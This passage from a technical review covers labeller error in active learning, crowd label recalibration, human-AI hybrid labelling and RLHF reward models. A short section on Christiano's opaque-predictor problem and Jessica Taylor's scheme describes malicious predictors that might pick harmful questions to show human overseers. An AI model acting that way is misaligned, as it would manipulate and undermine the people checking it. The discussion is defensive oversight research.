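Declining to answer can be much more useful than guessing. For example, two labellers might look at an item one hundredth of the scale away from the cut-off. One always answers and is right 50.5% of the time, so it takes roughly 10,000 answers to tell which side of the cut-off the item is on. The other declines 99% of the time but is always right when they answer, so roughly 100 queries are enough. Yan and colleagues prove that the number of queries differs by about this much in general, because a "don't know" can't mislead the learner the way a wrong label can.

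The method assumes that people decline most often at the true cut-off. If labellers put the cut-off in the wrong place, like the cautious ones in the previous section, they will probably hesitate most there, and the learner will settle on the wrong cut-off. The rate of declining must also rise steadily towards the cut-off. If labellers decline 68% of the time over a wide stretch around it, the learner can't use their refusals to locate it. Labellers may also hardly ever decline, as in the experiment that Eckman and colleagues cite.

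*Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) extends the idea to labellers who decline to answer at an unknown rate, for example because they have a blind spot. In its experiments, the new selection rules were useful compared with random selection and ordinary active learning.

The classifier can also decline to classify an item. In *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, declining carries a slightly smaller penalty than guessing at random. The number of labels needed then grows only with a power of the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, however noisy the labels are. *Interactive Machine Learning* adds that the classifier declines only where the labels are close to a coin flip. This would suit a hospital where doctors can take over the declined cases. The classifier would not decline an item that nearly all labellers get wrong, because those labels are far from a coin flip.

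### Labellers who follow simple rules

*Active learning with human heuristics* (Ravichandran, Sudarsanam and colleagues, 2024) tested active learning with simulated labellers whose mistakes follow a pattern. These labellers use two rules of thumb from psychology. A fast-and-frugal tree checks up to three features in order and can stop with an answer after each one. Tallying counts the features that point towards a class, giving each the same weight, and compares the total with a threshold. The labellers always give the same answer to the same item, so asking again gives no new information.

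Across 15 datasets, most of them medical, the mistakes clustered on items whose important features had values near the median, as one would expect from a tree that splits each feature at its median.

Ravichandran and colleagues then designed a selection rule called inverse information density. It takes the model's uncertainty about an item and subtracts a measure of how typical the item is, calculated only from features that correlate with the labels so far. The rule therefore favours uncertain items that are unusual, whereas the standard density rule favours uncertain items that are typical.

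They report an 87% improvement over the best existing rule, but this figure compares small gains over random selection. Dividing the areas under their learning curves by the maximum possible area gives a rough average accuracy during training:

| Source of labels | Random selection | Uncertainty sampling | Inverse information density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 80.8% | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| Simulated rules of thumb | 73.4% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

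The biased labels reduced the advantage of uncertainty sampling over random selection from about one and a half points to a third of a point. The new rule roughly doubled the remaining advantage. The improvement was fairly consistent, since with one type of classifier the new rule was best or joint best on 13 of the 15 datasets for the tree and 12 for tallying. But the labelling errors lowered performance by seven to nine points, and no selection rule recovered more than a small part of that loss. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people label this way.

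### Predicting where labellers will disagree

Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé (2023), in *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?*, estimate the labellers' disagreement before choosing queries. They collect several labels for a small random sample and train a model to predict the entropy of people's labels on any item. The learner then queries the item on which the classifier's entropy differs most from the predicted human entropy:

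$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left| H_{\text{model}}(x) - \hat H_{\text{labellers}}(x) \right|$$

A label will help when the classifier is uncertain about an example but people are likely to agree on it. If people are also unsure, the classifier's uncertainty is justified, so the learner queries a different example.

For yes-or-no labels, this difference can equal the information value of an answer, described in the previous section. For the two ads compared there, a classifier that predicts labellers' answers would give the same two values, so the rule would pick the more useful query. This match is an inference from the two formulas, and it holds only if people disagree about an item because some of them err. Unlike the information value, the absolute value of the difference also leads the learner to return to items on which the classifier is confident but people probably disagree.

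Baumler and colleagues tested the new method by replaying existing ratings of hate speech and toxic comments. Uncertainty sampling did worse than random selection at learning whether a comment dehumanises people, a question on which two labellers gave different ratings 69% of the time. It did better than random selection at learning whether a comment calls for genocide, where they differed 37% of the time. On the dehumanisation question, the new method needed about 566 labels, including those used to train the disagreement model, to match what the best alternative achieved with 1,022. On one set of Wikipedia comments, it needed slightly more labels than uncertainty sampling.

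On one task, about 100 comments with three labels each were enough to train the disagreement model, which suggests that learning about labellers need not use up the budget. However, the method aims to reproduce the spread of people's answers, so if everyone makes the same mistake, the predicted disagreement is zero and the learner treats their answer as settled. Baumler and colleagues add that anyone using the method on new labels would have to check that the disagreement is genuine and not some other kind of noise.

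### Forgetting, mood and fatigue

The methods so far treat the labeller's error rate on an item as fixed. Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, let it depend on what the labeller has seen recently. They studied people who sort tweets about a hurricane into four categories, such as damage to infrastructure or people affected. Their model gives the probability of an error as

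$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-\alpha t+\lambda}}$$

where $t$ is the number of tweets since the labeller last saw that category. With the values they estimated from crowd workers, the error rate is 23% after two tweets, 32% after fourteen and 59% after fifty. It levels off at 75%, the error rate of someone guessing among four categories.

There is little evidence for this curve. In the main crowd experiment, 44 people labelled 20 tweets each, with tweets about affected people in positions 4, 6 and 20. The error rates on those three tweets were 32%, 18% and 48%. The rise after the long gap fits forgetting, but position 20 was also the end of the task, so tiredness or haste could explain it.

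Their selection rule starts with tweets on which the classifier's confidence is between 30 and 70%. It then leaves out one category at a time, choosing one that has appeared very recently and whose labels seem to hurt predictions for the others. In simulations of three hurricanes, with no human participants, the rule worked better than uncertainty sampling when the simulated labeller forgot according to the formula. When the labeller never forgot, the rule, uncertainty sampling and random sampling performed about equally.

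*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning*, a 2025 master's thesis by Diana Mortágua, presents a method for choosing who answers each query. The method ranks 30 simulated labellers by their past accuracy, current mood and fatigue. Each point of mood on a ten-point scale changes a labeller's accuracy by 6%. Fatigue lowers accuracy by 2% after 50 labels and by another 2% after every 20 more. In a second version, each of these drops is 4%.

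In the first version, the new selector obtained 37% more correct labels than one that used only past accuracy, and in the second it obtained 42% more. The accuracy of the resulting classifiers rose by only 2.5% and 3.7%. On a breast cancer dataset, accuracy didn't rise, because the classifier was more than 95% accurate from the start.

The new selector had a large advantage because it had access to each labeller's mood and the rules that generated the errors. The comparison was also harsh on the older method, which ignores fatigue and so can keep sending work to the same labeller. In the milder version, someone who answered all 408 queries in two consecutive work periods would lose 36 percentage points of accuracy. Real organisers would notice such a decline or limit people's hours. The literature that Mortágua reviewed gave no figures for fatigue in labelling, so the penalties are assumptions.

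### Choosing preference comparisons

An early attempt at active learning for reward models failed before labeller error became the main issue. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving trained an ensemble of reward models and used their disagreement to choose which comparisons to label, but this did no better than random selection. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its disagreement was only weakly related to its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the models were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model.

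Newer papers use better statistical methods but still say little about labellers' mistakes. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) looks for pairs of replies with nearly equal scores, because the most ambiguous pairs are held to be informative. This makes sense in the standard reward model, where labellers' choices vary in a known way. If $p$ is the probability that a labeller prefers the first reply, the statistical information one choice gives about the gap in scores is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a tie and only 0.045 for a gap of three points.

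Asking mostly about near-ties could amplify a bias. Suppose labellers unknowingly give the longer reply a bonus of half a point. The longer of two equally good replies then wins 62% of the time, so the learner will receive a lot of evidence that length is good. If the longer reply is better by three points, the bonus only raises its chance of winning from 95% to 97%. These figures come from the standard formula, and nobody seems to have tested the effect on an active learner.

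*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that choose a comparison and a labeller together. Each labeller $j$ has a reliability $\beta_j$, which multiplies the gap in scores:

$$P_j(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_j(r_A-r_B)}}$$

When two replies differ by one point, a labeller with a reliability of 2 picks the better one 88% of the time, and a labeller with a reliability of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. The review notes that many of these methods assume a labeller has the same expertise in every context. A labeller with positive reliability also picks the better reply more often than not, so the formula can't represent someone who is consistently fooled by a certain kind of bad reply.

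Most tests still use simulated labellers. The simulated labeller in *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025) makes random errors, but the one in the main experiments of *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always prefers the option with the higher true reward. In a further test in the 2026 paper, which used preferences from real crowd workers, none of the methods did better with active selection than with random selection. The experiment did not show whether this was due to labeller error, differences between labellers or something else.

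### Christiano's question about opaque predictors

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, posed a harder version of the problem. Each day, a powerful system predicts how a human would answer 100,000 questions, and the human has time to answer only one of them. A day is bad if even one prediction is unacceptable. The task is to choose which question the human should answer to keep the number of bad days as low as possible.

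Choosing questions at random could be disastrous. Suppose ten corrections on the right questions would fix the system, but each bad day contains only one bad prediction. A random check finds that prediction once in 100,000 bad days, so ten corrections take about a million bad days. Christiano doubts that any strategy could guarantee fewer than about 1,000 bad days, but would be happy with any limit on them that doesn't depend on the number of questions.

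If the system kept an explicit list of hypotheses and at least one in a thousand was good, the human could answer whichever question divided the hypotheses most, and there would be at most 1,000 bad days. An opaque predictor, such as a large neural network, has no such list. Having it identify the questions it will predict badly isn't enough, because some answers are hard for anyone to predict, and a poor prediction there doesn't mean that more training would help. The learner also needs an estimate of how much better a good predictor would do on the same question, and Christiano sees no clear way to get one.

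This is closely related to the problem of labeller error, since a learner that can't separate what it hasn't yet learned from the randomness in people's answers wastes queries on the randomness. But Christiano's system is supposed to predict what people answer, mistakes included, so even a perfect solution would not produce correct answers to questions people get wrong.

*A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, by Jessica Taylor, considers a list of predictors, one of which is known to be good while the rest may be malicious. Asking the human about disagreements would expose the bad ones, but a malicious predictor could choose to disagree on a strange question that is harmful for a human to see. Taylor's learner therefore considers only questions that come up naturally. If the predictors with good records disagree on one, the human answers it and the learner updates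 every predictor's score. Otherwise the learner gives the answer they agree on.

In the simplest case, where every predictor gives a definite answer, each such question rules out at least one bad predictor, so with ten predictors the human has to answer at most nine questions. This depends on treating the human's answer as correct. If the aim were to predict true answers instead of human ones, and the human were wrong 10% of the time, a predictor that was always right would have only a 39% chance of surviving nine questions. A scoring system could allow for occasional mistakes, but the good predictor would still lose points on any kind of question that people usually get wrong.

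Taylor also points out that a disagreement may arise when there is no time to consult anyone. A partial remedy is to look for likely disagreements in advance, using a search too weak for a malicious predictor to exploit.

### What remains unsolved

The general problem can be written down briefly. At step $t$, the learner asks labeller $j_t$ about item $x_t$ and receives the answer $y_t$. If $z(x)$ is the correct label, then

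$$P(y_t \ne z(x_t)) = e(x_t, j_t, c_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the labeller's condition at the time, including what they have just seen. The learner knows neither $z$ nor $e$. It has one budget for ordinary labels and gold items, and it has to choose its queries so that the final classifier is as accurate as possible against $z$. The methods above each solve a special case, by assuming a reliable expert, a known pattern of error or a labeller who doesn't change.

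The classifier and the error model are trained on the same answers, which can make labeller error hard to identify. Suppose labellers call a certain kind of ad clickbait 60% of the time. Perhaps 60% of those ads are clickbait and the labellers are always right, or perhaps all of them are and the labellers miss 40%. Collecting several labels per ad would distinguish these two cases, but it would not reveal a mistake that nearly everyone makes. An active learner also uses its estimate of labeller error to choose queries. If it estimates that labellers are unreliable on such ads, it stops asking about them, and if it estimates that they are reliable, it treats their answers as correct. Either way, it collects little evidence that could correct the estimate. This is an inference from how the selection rules work, and none of the experiments above measured it.

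Testing a learner on the same kind of labels it was trained on can hide its mistakes. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) show this directly in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*. They used tweets that had each been labelled offensive or not by about ten people, and for each tweet they kept the label from the person most biased with respect to African American English. As uncertainty sampling added more of these labels, the classifier's accuracy gap between dialects appeared to shrink when measured against the same kind of labels, but grew when measured against more careful ones. Other selection rules, including random sampling, gave similar results, so the choice of queries was not the main cause.

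The chosen items are also unrepresentative. Suppose labellers are wrong on 30% of the tenth of items nearest the decision boundary and on 5% of the rest, or 7.5% overall. If nine in ten queries come from near the boundary, labellers will be wrong on 27.5% of all queries. An organiser can correct for this by weighting the answers, but only if every item had a known, nonzero chance of selection. A learner that always takes the most uncertain item gives most of the pool no chance. The usual remedy is to reserve some queries for random items, which leaves less money for the useful ones.

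Gold items would help most near the boundary, where they are hardest to get because experts take longest and disagree most. To estimate an error rate of about 40% to within five percentage points, an organiser needs roughly 370 gold items of that kind, compared with about 73 for an error rate of 5%. Anyone who had 370 correct labels for items near the boundary could simply train the classifier on them. An error model is therefore worth building only if its estimates from some gold items also hold for many other items.

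Finally, the choice of queries changes the labeller's error rates. Suppose 10% of all ads are clickbait, but half of those the learner selects are. Because of the prevalence effect, the ideal labeller from the section on cognitive science would miss a much smaller share of the clickbait among the queries than in a random stream, but would raise many more false alarms. An error model fitted to randomly chosen ads would be badly wrong about the labeller's errors on the queries. Real people may adjust less, or even in the opposite direction, so the size of the effect in active learning is unknown. An organiser could keep the share of clickbait at 10% by adding 400 harmless ads for every 100 queries.

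### An experiment that could test a solution

Short programs would be a good test case, because people often misjudge whether a program works and the experimenters can check by running it. Labellers would read each program and decide whether it gives the right result. A small share of the programs should contain a fault that most people overlook, such as a loop that skips the last item in a list. The learner would see the correct answer only for the gold items it requested.

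Live labellers are essential, since replaying old answers can't show how the queries affect people. The experimenters would give each of these selection rules the same budget:

- random selection
- uncertainty sampling
- the information value of an answer, with an error model that the learner builds as it goes
- the same information value, with error rates that the experimenters measured beforehand on thousands of answers from other people

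Within each group, half the labellers would see only the learner's queries. The other half would see extra programs that keep the share of faulty ones constant. One query in ten would be a random program, to check the error model on items the learner did not choose. Each condition would need perhaps ten runs with new labellers, because one unlucky early answer can affect the rest of the run.

The experimenters would score the classifiers on 10,000 new programs, which is easy because no one has to label them. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error from the choice of test programs would be 0.4 percentage points. They should separately report accuracy on programs with the commonly overlooked fault, since a classifier could do well overall while repeating the labellers' mistake on every one of those programs.

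If using the error rates measured beforehand doesn't improve on uncertainty sampling, a better error model is unlikely to help choose queries on this task. If those rates help but the learned error model doesn't, the obstacle is the resources needed to learn it. If the learned model works only for labellers who also saw the extra programs, the learner's choice of queries has probably changed the error rates the model was meant to predict.

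## Correcting labels in annotation pipelines

Predictions of error are also useful after a labeller has answered. If a label is probably wrong, the organisers can give it less weight, change it, ask more people, pass the item to an expert or an AI system, or discard it. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* explores the first option on 1,511 photographs of skin lesions, combining people's answers based on their performance on training images and features of the task. The best option depends mainly on how serious the consequences of a wrong label would be.

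### Choosing a response by its expected cost

Let $c_k$ be the cost of response $k$, $e_k$ the chance that the label is still wrong afterwards, and $L$ the cost of a wrong label. The organisers should choose the response with the lowest

$$c_k + e_k L$$

Suppose a labeller calls an ad harmless, the error model puts the chance of a mistake at 30%, and a wrong label costs 10 dollars. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that people checking facts made about 25 ratings an hour. At that pace and a wage of 15 dollars an hour, another labeller's rating costs 60 cents. The remaining figures are invented. Other labellers are wrong about such ads 20% of the time, an expert charges 4 dollars and is wrong 2% of the time, and an AI rater costs 5 cents and is wrong 40% of the time. Discarding the ad loses an example worth 6 dollars.

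| Response | Cost of the response (dollars) | Chance of a wrong label | Expected total (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the label | 0 | 30% | 3.00 |
| Change it to "clickbait" | 0 | 70% | 7.00 |
| Ask two more people and take the majority | 1.20 | 13.6% | 2.56 |
| Ask an expert | 4.00 | 2% | 4.20 |
| Use the AI's label | 0.05 | 40% | 4.05 |
| Discard the ad | 6.00 | – | 6.00 |

Asking two more people is cheapest here. Keeping the label would be cheapest if a wrong label cost 5 dollars, and paying the expert would be cheapest if it cost 30. Changing a yes-or-no label without new evidence makes sense only if the chance of a mistake is above 50%, so it requires well-calibrated predictions. Apple's error model was good enough to direct an audit, but it would have changed several correct ratings for every wrong one.

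The table omits reweighting because it does little for a single label. If a label's harm and benefit both grow in proportion to its weight, giving it half weight costs 4.50 dollars, halfway between the cost of keeping it and the cost of discarding it. Weights are more useful for combining several people's answers.

The 13.6% figure depends on the two extra labellers erring independently of the first. If each of them is instead wrong 60% of the time when the first labeller is wrong, and 20% of the time otherwise, the majority is wrong 28% of the time. Asking them then costs 4 dollars in total, which is more than keeping the label. The organisers therefore have to predict the errors of the extra labellers as well as those of the first.

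It also helps to know why labellers are unsure. In *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd* (Chen, 2023), labellers mark a range on a scale instead of a single point. If most labellers mark a wide range, the item is ambiguous, and the organisers collect more context for it. If labellers mark narrow ranges in different places, they disagree, and the organisers ask them to discuss the item, then use the outcome to write clearer guidelines.

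### Majorities that miss more than individuals

Asking more people can backfire when positives are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) first reanalyses two experiments in which students picked out blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of leukaemia, from images of white blood cells. Three specialists had supplied the correct labels for the 300 images. The students knew what share of each block of images were blasts, and received no feedback on their answers during the main part of the experiment.

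In the first experiment, 39 students saw blocks in which 25, 50 or 75% of the cells were blasts, and majorities of seven generally made fewer mistakes than individuals. The second experiment, with 57 students, used more extreme shares. When 10% of the cells were blasts, individuals missed 51.1% of them and majorities missed even more. Majorities also raised more false alarms than individuals when 90% of the cells were blasts. The prevalence effect had pushed both of the individuals' error rates above 50%, and majority voting increases an error rate that is already above 50%.

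### Changing the gold items and the form of the answer

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app on which people label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. The 290 participants who completed at least 200 images each had been randomly assigned to one of four groups. A third of the images they saw were gold items, which gave them immediate feedback and determined who won the prizes. The rest stood for images a real client would want labelled, and in every group 20% of these were blasts.

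The groups differed in the share of gold items that were blasts, either 20% or 50%, and in how participants answered. Some answered yes or no, while others used a slider to give the probability of a blast. Scoring for the slider groups penalised confident mistakes heavily, which encouraged honest answers.

When 20% of the gold items were blasts, individuals missed 35 to 40% of the blasts, whichever kind of answer they gave, and raised false alarms on 10 to 15% of the other cells. When 50% were blasts, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two kinds of mistake became more evenly balanced. An organiser can thus shift the balance of labellers' mistakes by changing the mix of gold items, without changing the items that need labels.

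The balanced gold items also raised the share of blasts in all the images people saw from 20% to 30%, so feedback was not the only change. But feedback probably matters most. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) reduced the share of blasts from 50% to 20% without telling participants. When participants learned after each answer whether they were right, both novices and medical professionals became more reluctant to call a cell a blast. Without feedback, the reduction had little or no effect.

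Novices who began with feedback remained just as reluctant in the next block, where they got no feedback and half the cells were blasts again. *How one block of trials influences the next*, which involved 803 DiagnosUs users and images of skin lesions, also reports lasting effects of prevalence and feedback. A training session with few positives could therefore bias the work that follows.

To get one label per image, Epping and colleagues averaged nine people's answers. In the group with 20% blasts among the gold items, the averaged yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the blasts. Averaged probabilities missed considerably fewer, even without correction, because they preserve the difference between someone who thinks there is a 45% chance of a blast and someone who thinks there is a 5% chance, which is lost when both are counted as "no".

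### Recalibrating probabilities with two numbers

If a labeller's probabilities are wrong in a regular way, the organisers can correct them. Epping and colleagues used the formula

$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $f$ the corrected one. The number $\alpha$ changes how extreme the answers are. Below 1 it pulls them towards 50%, and above 1 it pushes them towards 0 or 100%. A positive $\beta$ raises every answer and a negative one lowers it. The organisers choose the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that best fit the gold items, then apply them to the items without known labels.

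Answers from people new to a task often need a large correction. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the same kind of blood cells. Their average $\alpha$ at the start was about 0.28 and their $\beta$ was close to zero, so an answer of 95% should be corrected to about 70%.

Epping and colleagues recalibrated twice. They first fitted the formula to each labeller separately and averaged the corrected probabilities of nine people. Then they fitted it again to those averages. With 20% blasts among the gold items, the results were as follows:

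| Labels from nine people | Blasts missed |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | 28% |
| Probabilities recalibrated for each labeller | about 55% |
| Probabilities recalibrated for each labeller, then for the crowd | about 9% |

The last method wrongly flagged only about 3% of the non-blast cells. The test images showed 150 blasts and 600 other cells, so the crowd missed about 14 blasts instead of 42 and wrongly flagged about 18 other cells.

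### Why correcting only the labellers made misses worse

Recalibrating each labeller separately raised the share of blasts that individuals missed to 58%. Suppose a labeller often gives cells a 70% chance of being blasts, but only 40% of those cells are. Recalibration correctly lowers the probability to 40%. But the experimenters counted a cell as a blast only if its probability was above 50%, so the correction would turn every blast among these cells into a miss. When positives are rare, an accurate probability seldom reaches 50% unless the evidence is strong.

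Averaging doesn't fix this, because it ignores how much stronger the evidence gets when several people agree. If 20% of all cells are blasts, a well-calibrated answer of 40% means that the labeller's impression of the cell is 2.7 times as likely to come from a blast as from another cell. Three independent answers of 40% would justify a probability of 83%, but their average is still 40%.

The results fit this explanation. About three quarters of the images whose average lay between 29% and 43% were blasts. The second recalibration corrects for this. For example, with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 2.8$, an average of 36% becomes about 75%, while an average of 10% becomes 2%. For yes-or-no decisions, this is the same as lowering the cut-off from 50% to 28%. The recalibration doesn't change the order of the images, so it only works if the crowd already gives most blasts higher probabilities than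 other cells.

Epping and colleagues also warn that the correction for a single labeller can be unstable. Someone who labelled the minimum of 200 images saw about 67 gold items, and in the group where 20% of images were blasts, only about 13 of those items were blasts. The correction for the crowd is much more reliable because it pools everyone's answers to the gold items.

### From corrected labels to trained networks

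The experimenters trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new images with known labels. In the group whose gold items were 20% blasts, the yes-or-no labels missed 28% of blasts, and classifiers trained on them missed 24%. Training therefore averaged out some of the labellers' mistakes, but most of the bias remained. Classifiers trained on that group's twice-recalibrated labels missed the fewest blasts and were much better calibrated than the others, although every classifier was less well calibrated than its training labels.

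*Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems*, by the same team, also found that recalibrated probabilities made classifiers more accurate and brought them closer to expert judgments. But it found a trade-off between calibration and matching people's uncertainty.

The correction needs gold items that resemble the rest of the work. In the field experiment they did, because the experimenters had split one collection of images at random. They also had 232 different gold images, plus rotated copies, for correcting the labels of 300 others. Few organisers have nearly as many gold items as unlabelled ones. Two numbers can be estimated from far fewer, but the experiment doesn't show how few would be enough. The formula also treats all items alike, so it can't correct a mistake that people make on only one kind of cell.

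Balanced gold items create a further difficulty. If half of them are positive, the fitted formula assumes that half of all items are. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which predicts antibiotic resistance in hospital patients, deals with the same problem when a hospital's resistance rate differs from the one in the training data. Applied to labelling, with $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ and $\pi_{\text{work}}$ as the shares of positives among the gold items and the ordinary work, its correction is

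$$\ln\frac{f'}{1-f'} = \ln\frac{f}{1-f} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{gold}}}{1-\pi_{\text{gold}}} + \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{work}}}{1-\pi_{\text{work}}}$$

If half the gold items but only 20% of the ordinary items are positive, the correction lowers a 60% probability that an ordinary item is positive to 27%. This assumes that positive gold items look like ordinary positives. Organisers would also have to estimate the true share of positives in the ordinary work from a random sample. Epping and colleagues recommend two sets of gold items, a balanced one for feedback and one with the natural share of positives for measuring errors.

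Another approach is to improve the labellers' own probabilities. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices practised with an image classifier that was right 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. A second group saw well-calibrated and therefore more extreme probabilities, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers. Only the first group was better calibrated when later working alone. Its average $\alpha$ rose from 0.29 to 0.55, so an answer of 95% now corresponded to about 83% instead of 70%.

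They did not become noticeably better than the other groups at recognising blasts. They probably learned mainly to be less sure of themselves. Half the cells were blasts throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether this training would reduce misses when blasts are rare.

### When people check an AI's suggestions

Many organisations now have an AI system suggest a label and pay people only to check it. An error model for this work has to predict when a checker will accept a wrong suggestion. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The experimenters wrote the "AI" suggestions themselves to control the mistakes. Each person checked ten suggestions. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

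The best predictor of missed corrections was a person's attitude to AI, which 1,230 of the participants had reported in a survey a week earlier. People who viewed AI and automation favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate overall. Sceptics found more of the mistakes but also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted accuracy better than age, sex or ethnicity did, even though each figure was either right or wrong under written rules. However, the study measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so something else about the sceptics may explain their accuracy.

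Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this extra work made them reject fewer suggestions. It did not make them less accurate overall, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Beck and colleagues propose having one group look for mistakes and another correct them, so that finding a mistake doesn't create more work for the person who finds it.

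Offering a bonus for accuracy made little difference. Half the participants could earn an extra 75 pence, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate tenth. They changed very slightly more suggestions than the others, including correct ones, but were no more accurate. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been doing their best. The mistakes fit the last explanation, because more effort doesn't help much if someone doesn't understand a rule. Participants caught 82% of the wrong figures that looked like typing errors and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke one of the reporting rules.

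It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions made people more or less accurate.

### Dividing the items between people and AI

An organiser can avoid some of these problems by having people and an AI system label separately, then using the answer from whichever is more likely to be right. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls combining separate human and AI labels "hybridisation". Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested it on 1,918 sentences, each either accurate or inaccurate, written by the company's Gemini models.

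Their AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that reached it. When confidence was 62% or lower, the majority verdict of several human raters replaced the AI's.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Human majority | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
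| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall, but on the 280 sentences they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, a difference of about 30 correct labels. At 5.5 ratings per sentence and 60 cents per rating, each additional correct label would cost about 31 dollars, and probably more, because these sentences take longer to check. By the cost rule above, dividing the work this way is worthwhile only if a wrong label costs at least that much. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may be a little smaller on new ones.

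The effect of the AI's help depended heavily on which parts of its work raters saw. When they saw its reasoning and verdict, they were more accurate on sentences the AI had judged correctly and less accurate on those it had judged wrongly. Search results and quotations alone raised accuracy from 71% to 79% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly and did no measurable harm on the others. By a later round, the raters had more practice and their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75% to 83%. The search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output made raters less accurate. An organiser still relying on an error model from the first round would have given them the wrong kind of help.

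*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider but less successful test, which collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including questions about facts, lies told by AI models and unsafe plans. The majority vote of three people was right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, so someone who always knew which answer to trust could have been right on 78.0%.

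No practical rule came close to that consistently. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the rule that had done best on the test items for each combination, it was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using either the people or the model, whichever was better, for every item. They deliberately chose tasks that were hard for AI models, and most of their rules had to work across several very different tasks. Jain and colleagues set one threshold for one task, which probably made their problem easier.

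AI assistance also made people's mistakes more like the AI's. Without help, majorities corrected 36.7% of Sonnet's errors. When people chose from three answers Sonnet proposed, they corrected only 20.6%, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. The fall was similar when Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of the answers. The sets of ratings were collected separately, so differences between the raters may account for some of the effect.

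The rules also had no good way to predict human error. Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. The level of agreement among the three people separated right majority answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.64. Shi and colleagues did not test an error model that, like Apple's, used the labellers' past records.

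## Modelling rater error in preference training

Training a chatbot against a reward model is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model usually describes labellers' mistakes with a single number, the reliability $\beta$, which multiplies the gap between the true scores of two replies:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(\beta(r_A - r_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

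If A is better by one point, a labeller with a $\beta$ of 1 prefers it 73% of the time, and one with a $\beta$ of 0.2 prefers it 55% of the time. Developers typically use one fixed $\beta$ for all labellers and comparisons.

A wrong value of $\beta$ does limited harm if it is wrong by the same factor everywhere. Suppose $\beta$ is really 0.2 and the developer assumes 1. If labellers prefer reply A to reply B 55% of the time, the developer infers a gap of 0.2 points instead of 1. Every other gap also shrinks by a factor of five, so the ranking of the replies stays correct.

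Differences in $\beta$ between comparisons can change the estimated ranking. Suppose reply B is worth 0 points, reply A is worth 1 and reply C is worth 2. Careful labellers with a $\beta$ of 1 compare A with B, and careless ones with a $\beta$ of 0.2 compare C with B. A wins 73% of its comparisons and C wins 60%. A developer who assumes a $\beta$ of 1 throughout estimates that A is worth 1 point and C is worth 0.4, although C is the better reply.

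### Errors that β cannot represent

A low $\beta$ can weaken a preference but can't represent labellers who usually pick the worse reply. Suppose reply A is half a point worse than B, but labellers unknowingly give it an extra point because it is longer. With a $\beta$ of 1, they choose A 62% of the time, and the reward model learns to score A half a point above B.

Lowering $\beta$ for this pair would make matters worse if the reward model still had to match the 62%. With a $\beta$ of 0.2, it would need a gap of 2.5 points in A's favour. The remedy is a separate bias term:

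$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(\beta(r_A - r_B) + b(A,B)\big)$$

If the developer knows that $b$ is 1 for this pair, the same 62% gives the correct gap of −0.5. The developer can't determine $b$ from the choices alone, but could estimate it from gold pairs of equally good replies that differ in length. If labellers chose the longer reply in 73% of those pairs, $b$ would be 1.

### Reliability that varies with the subject

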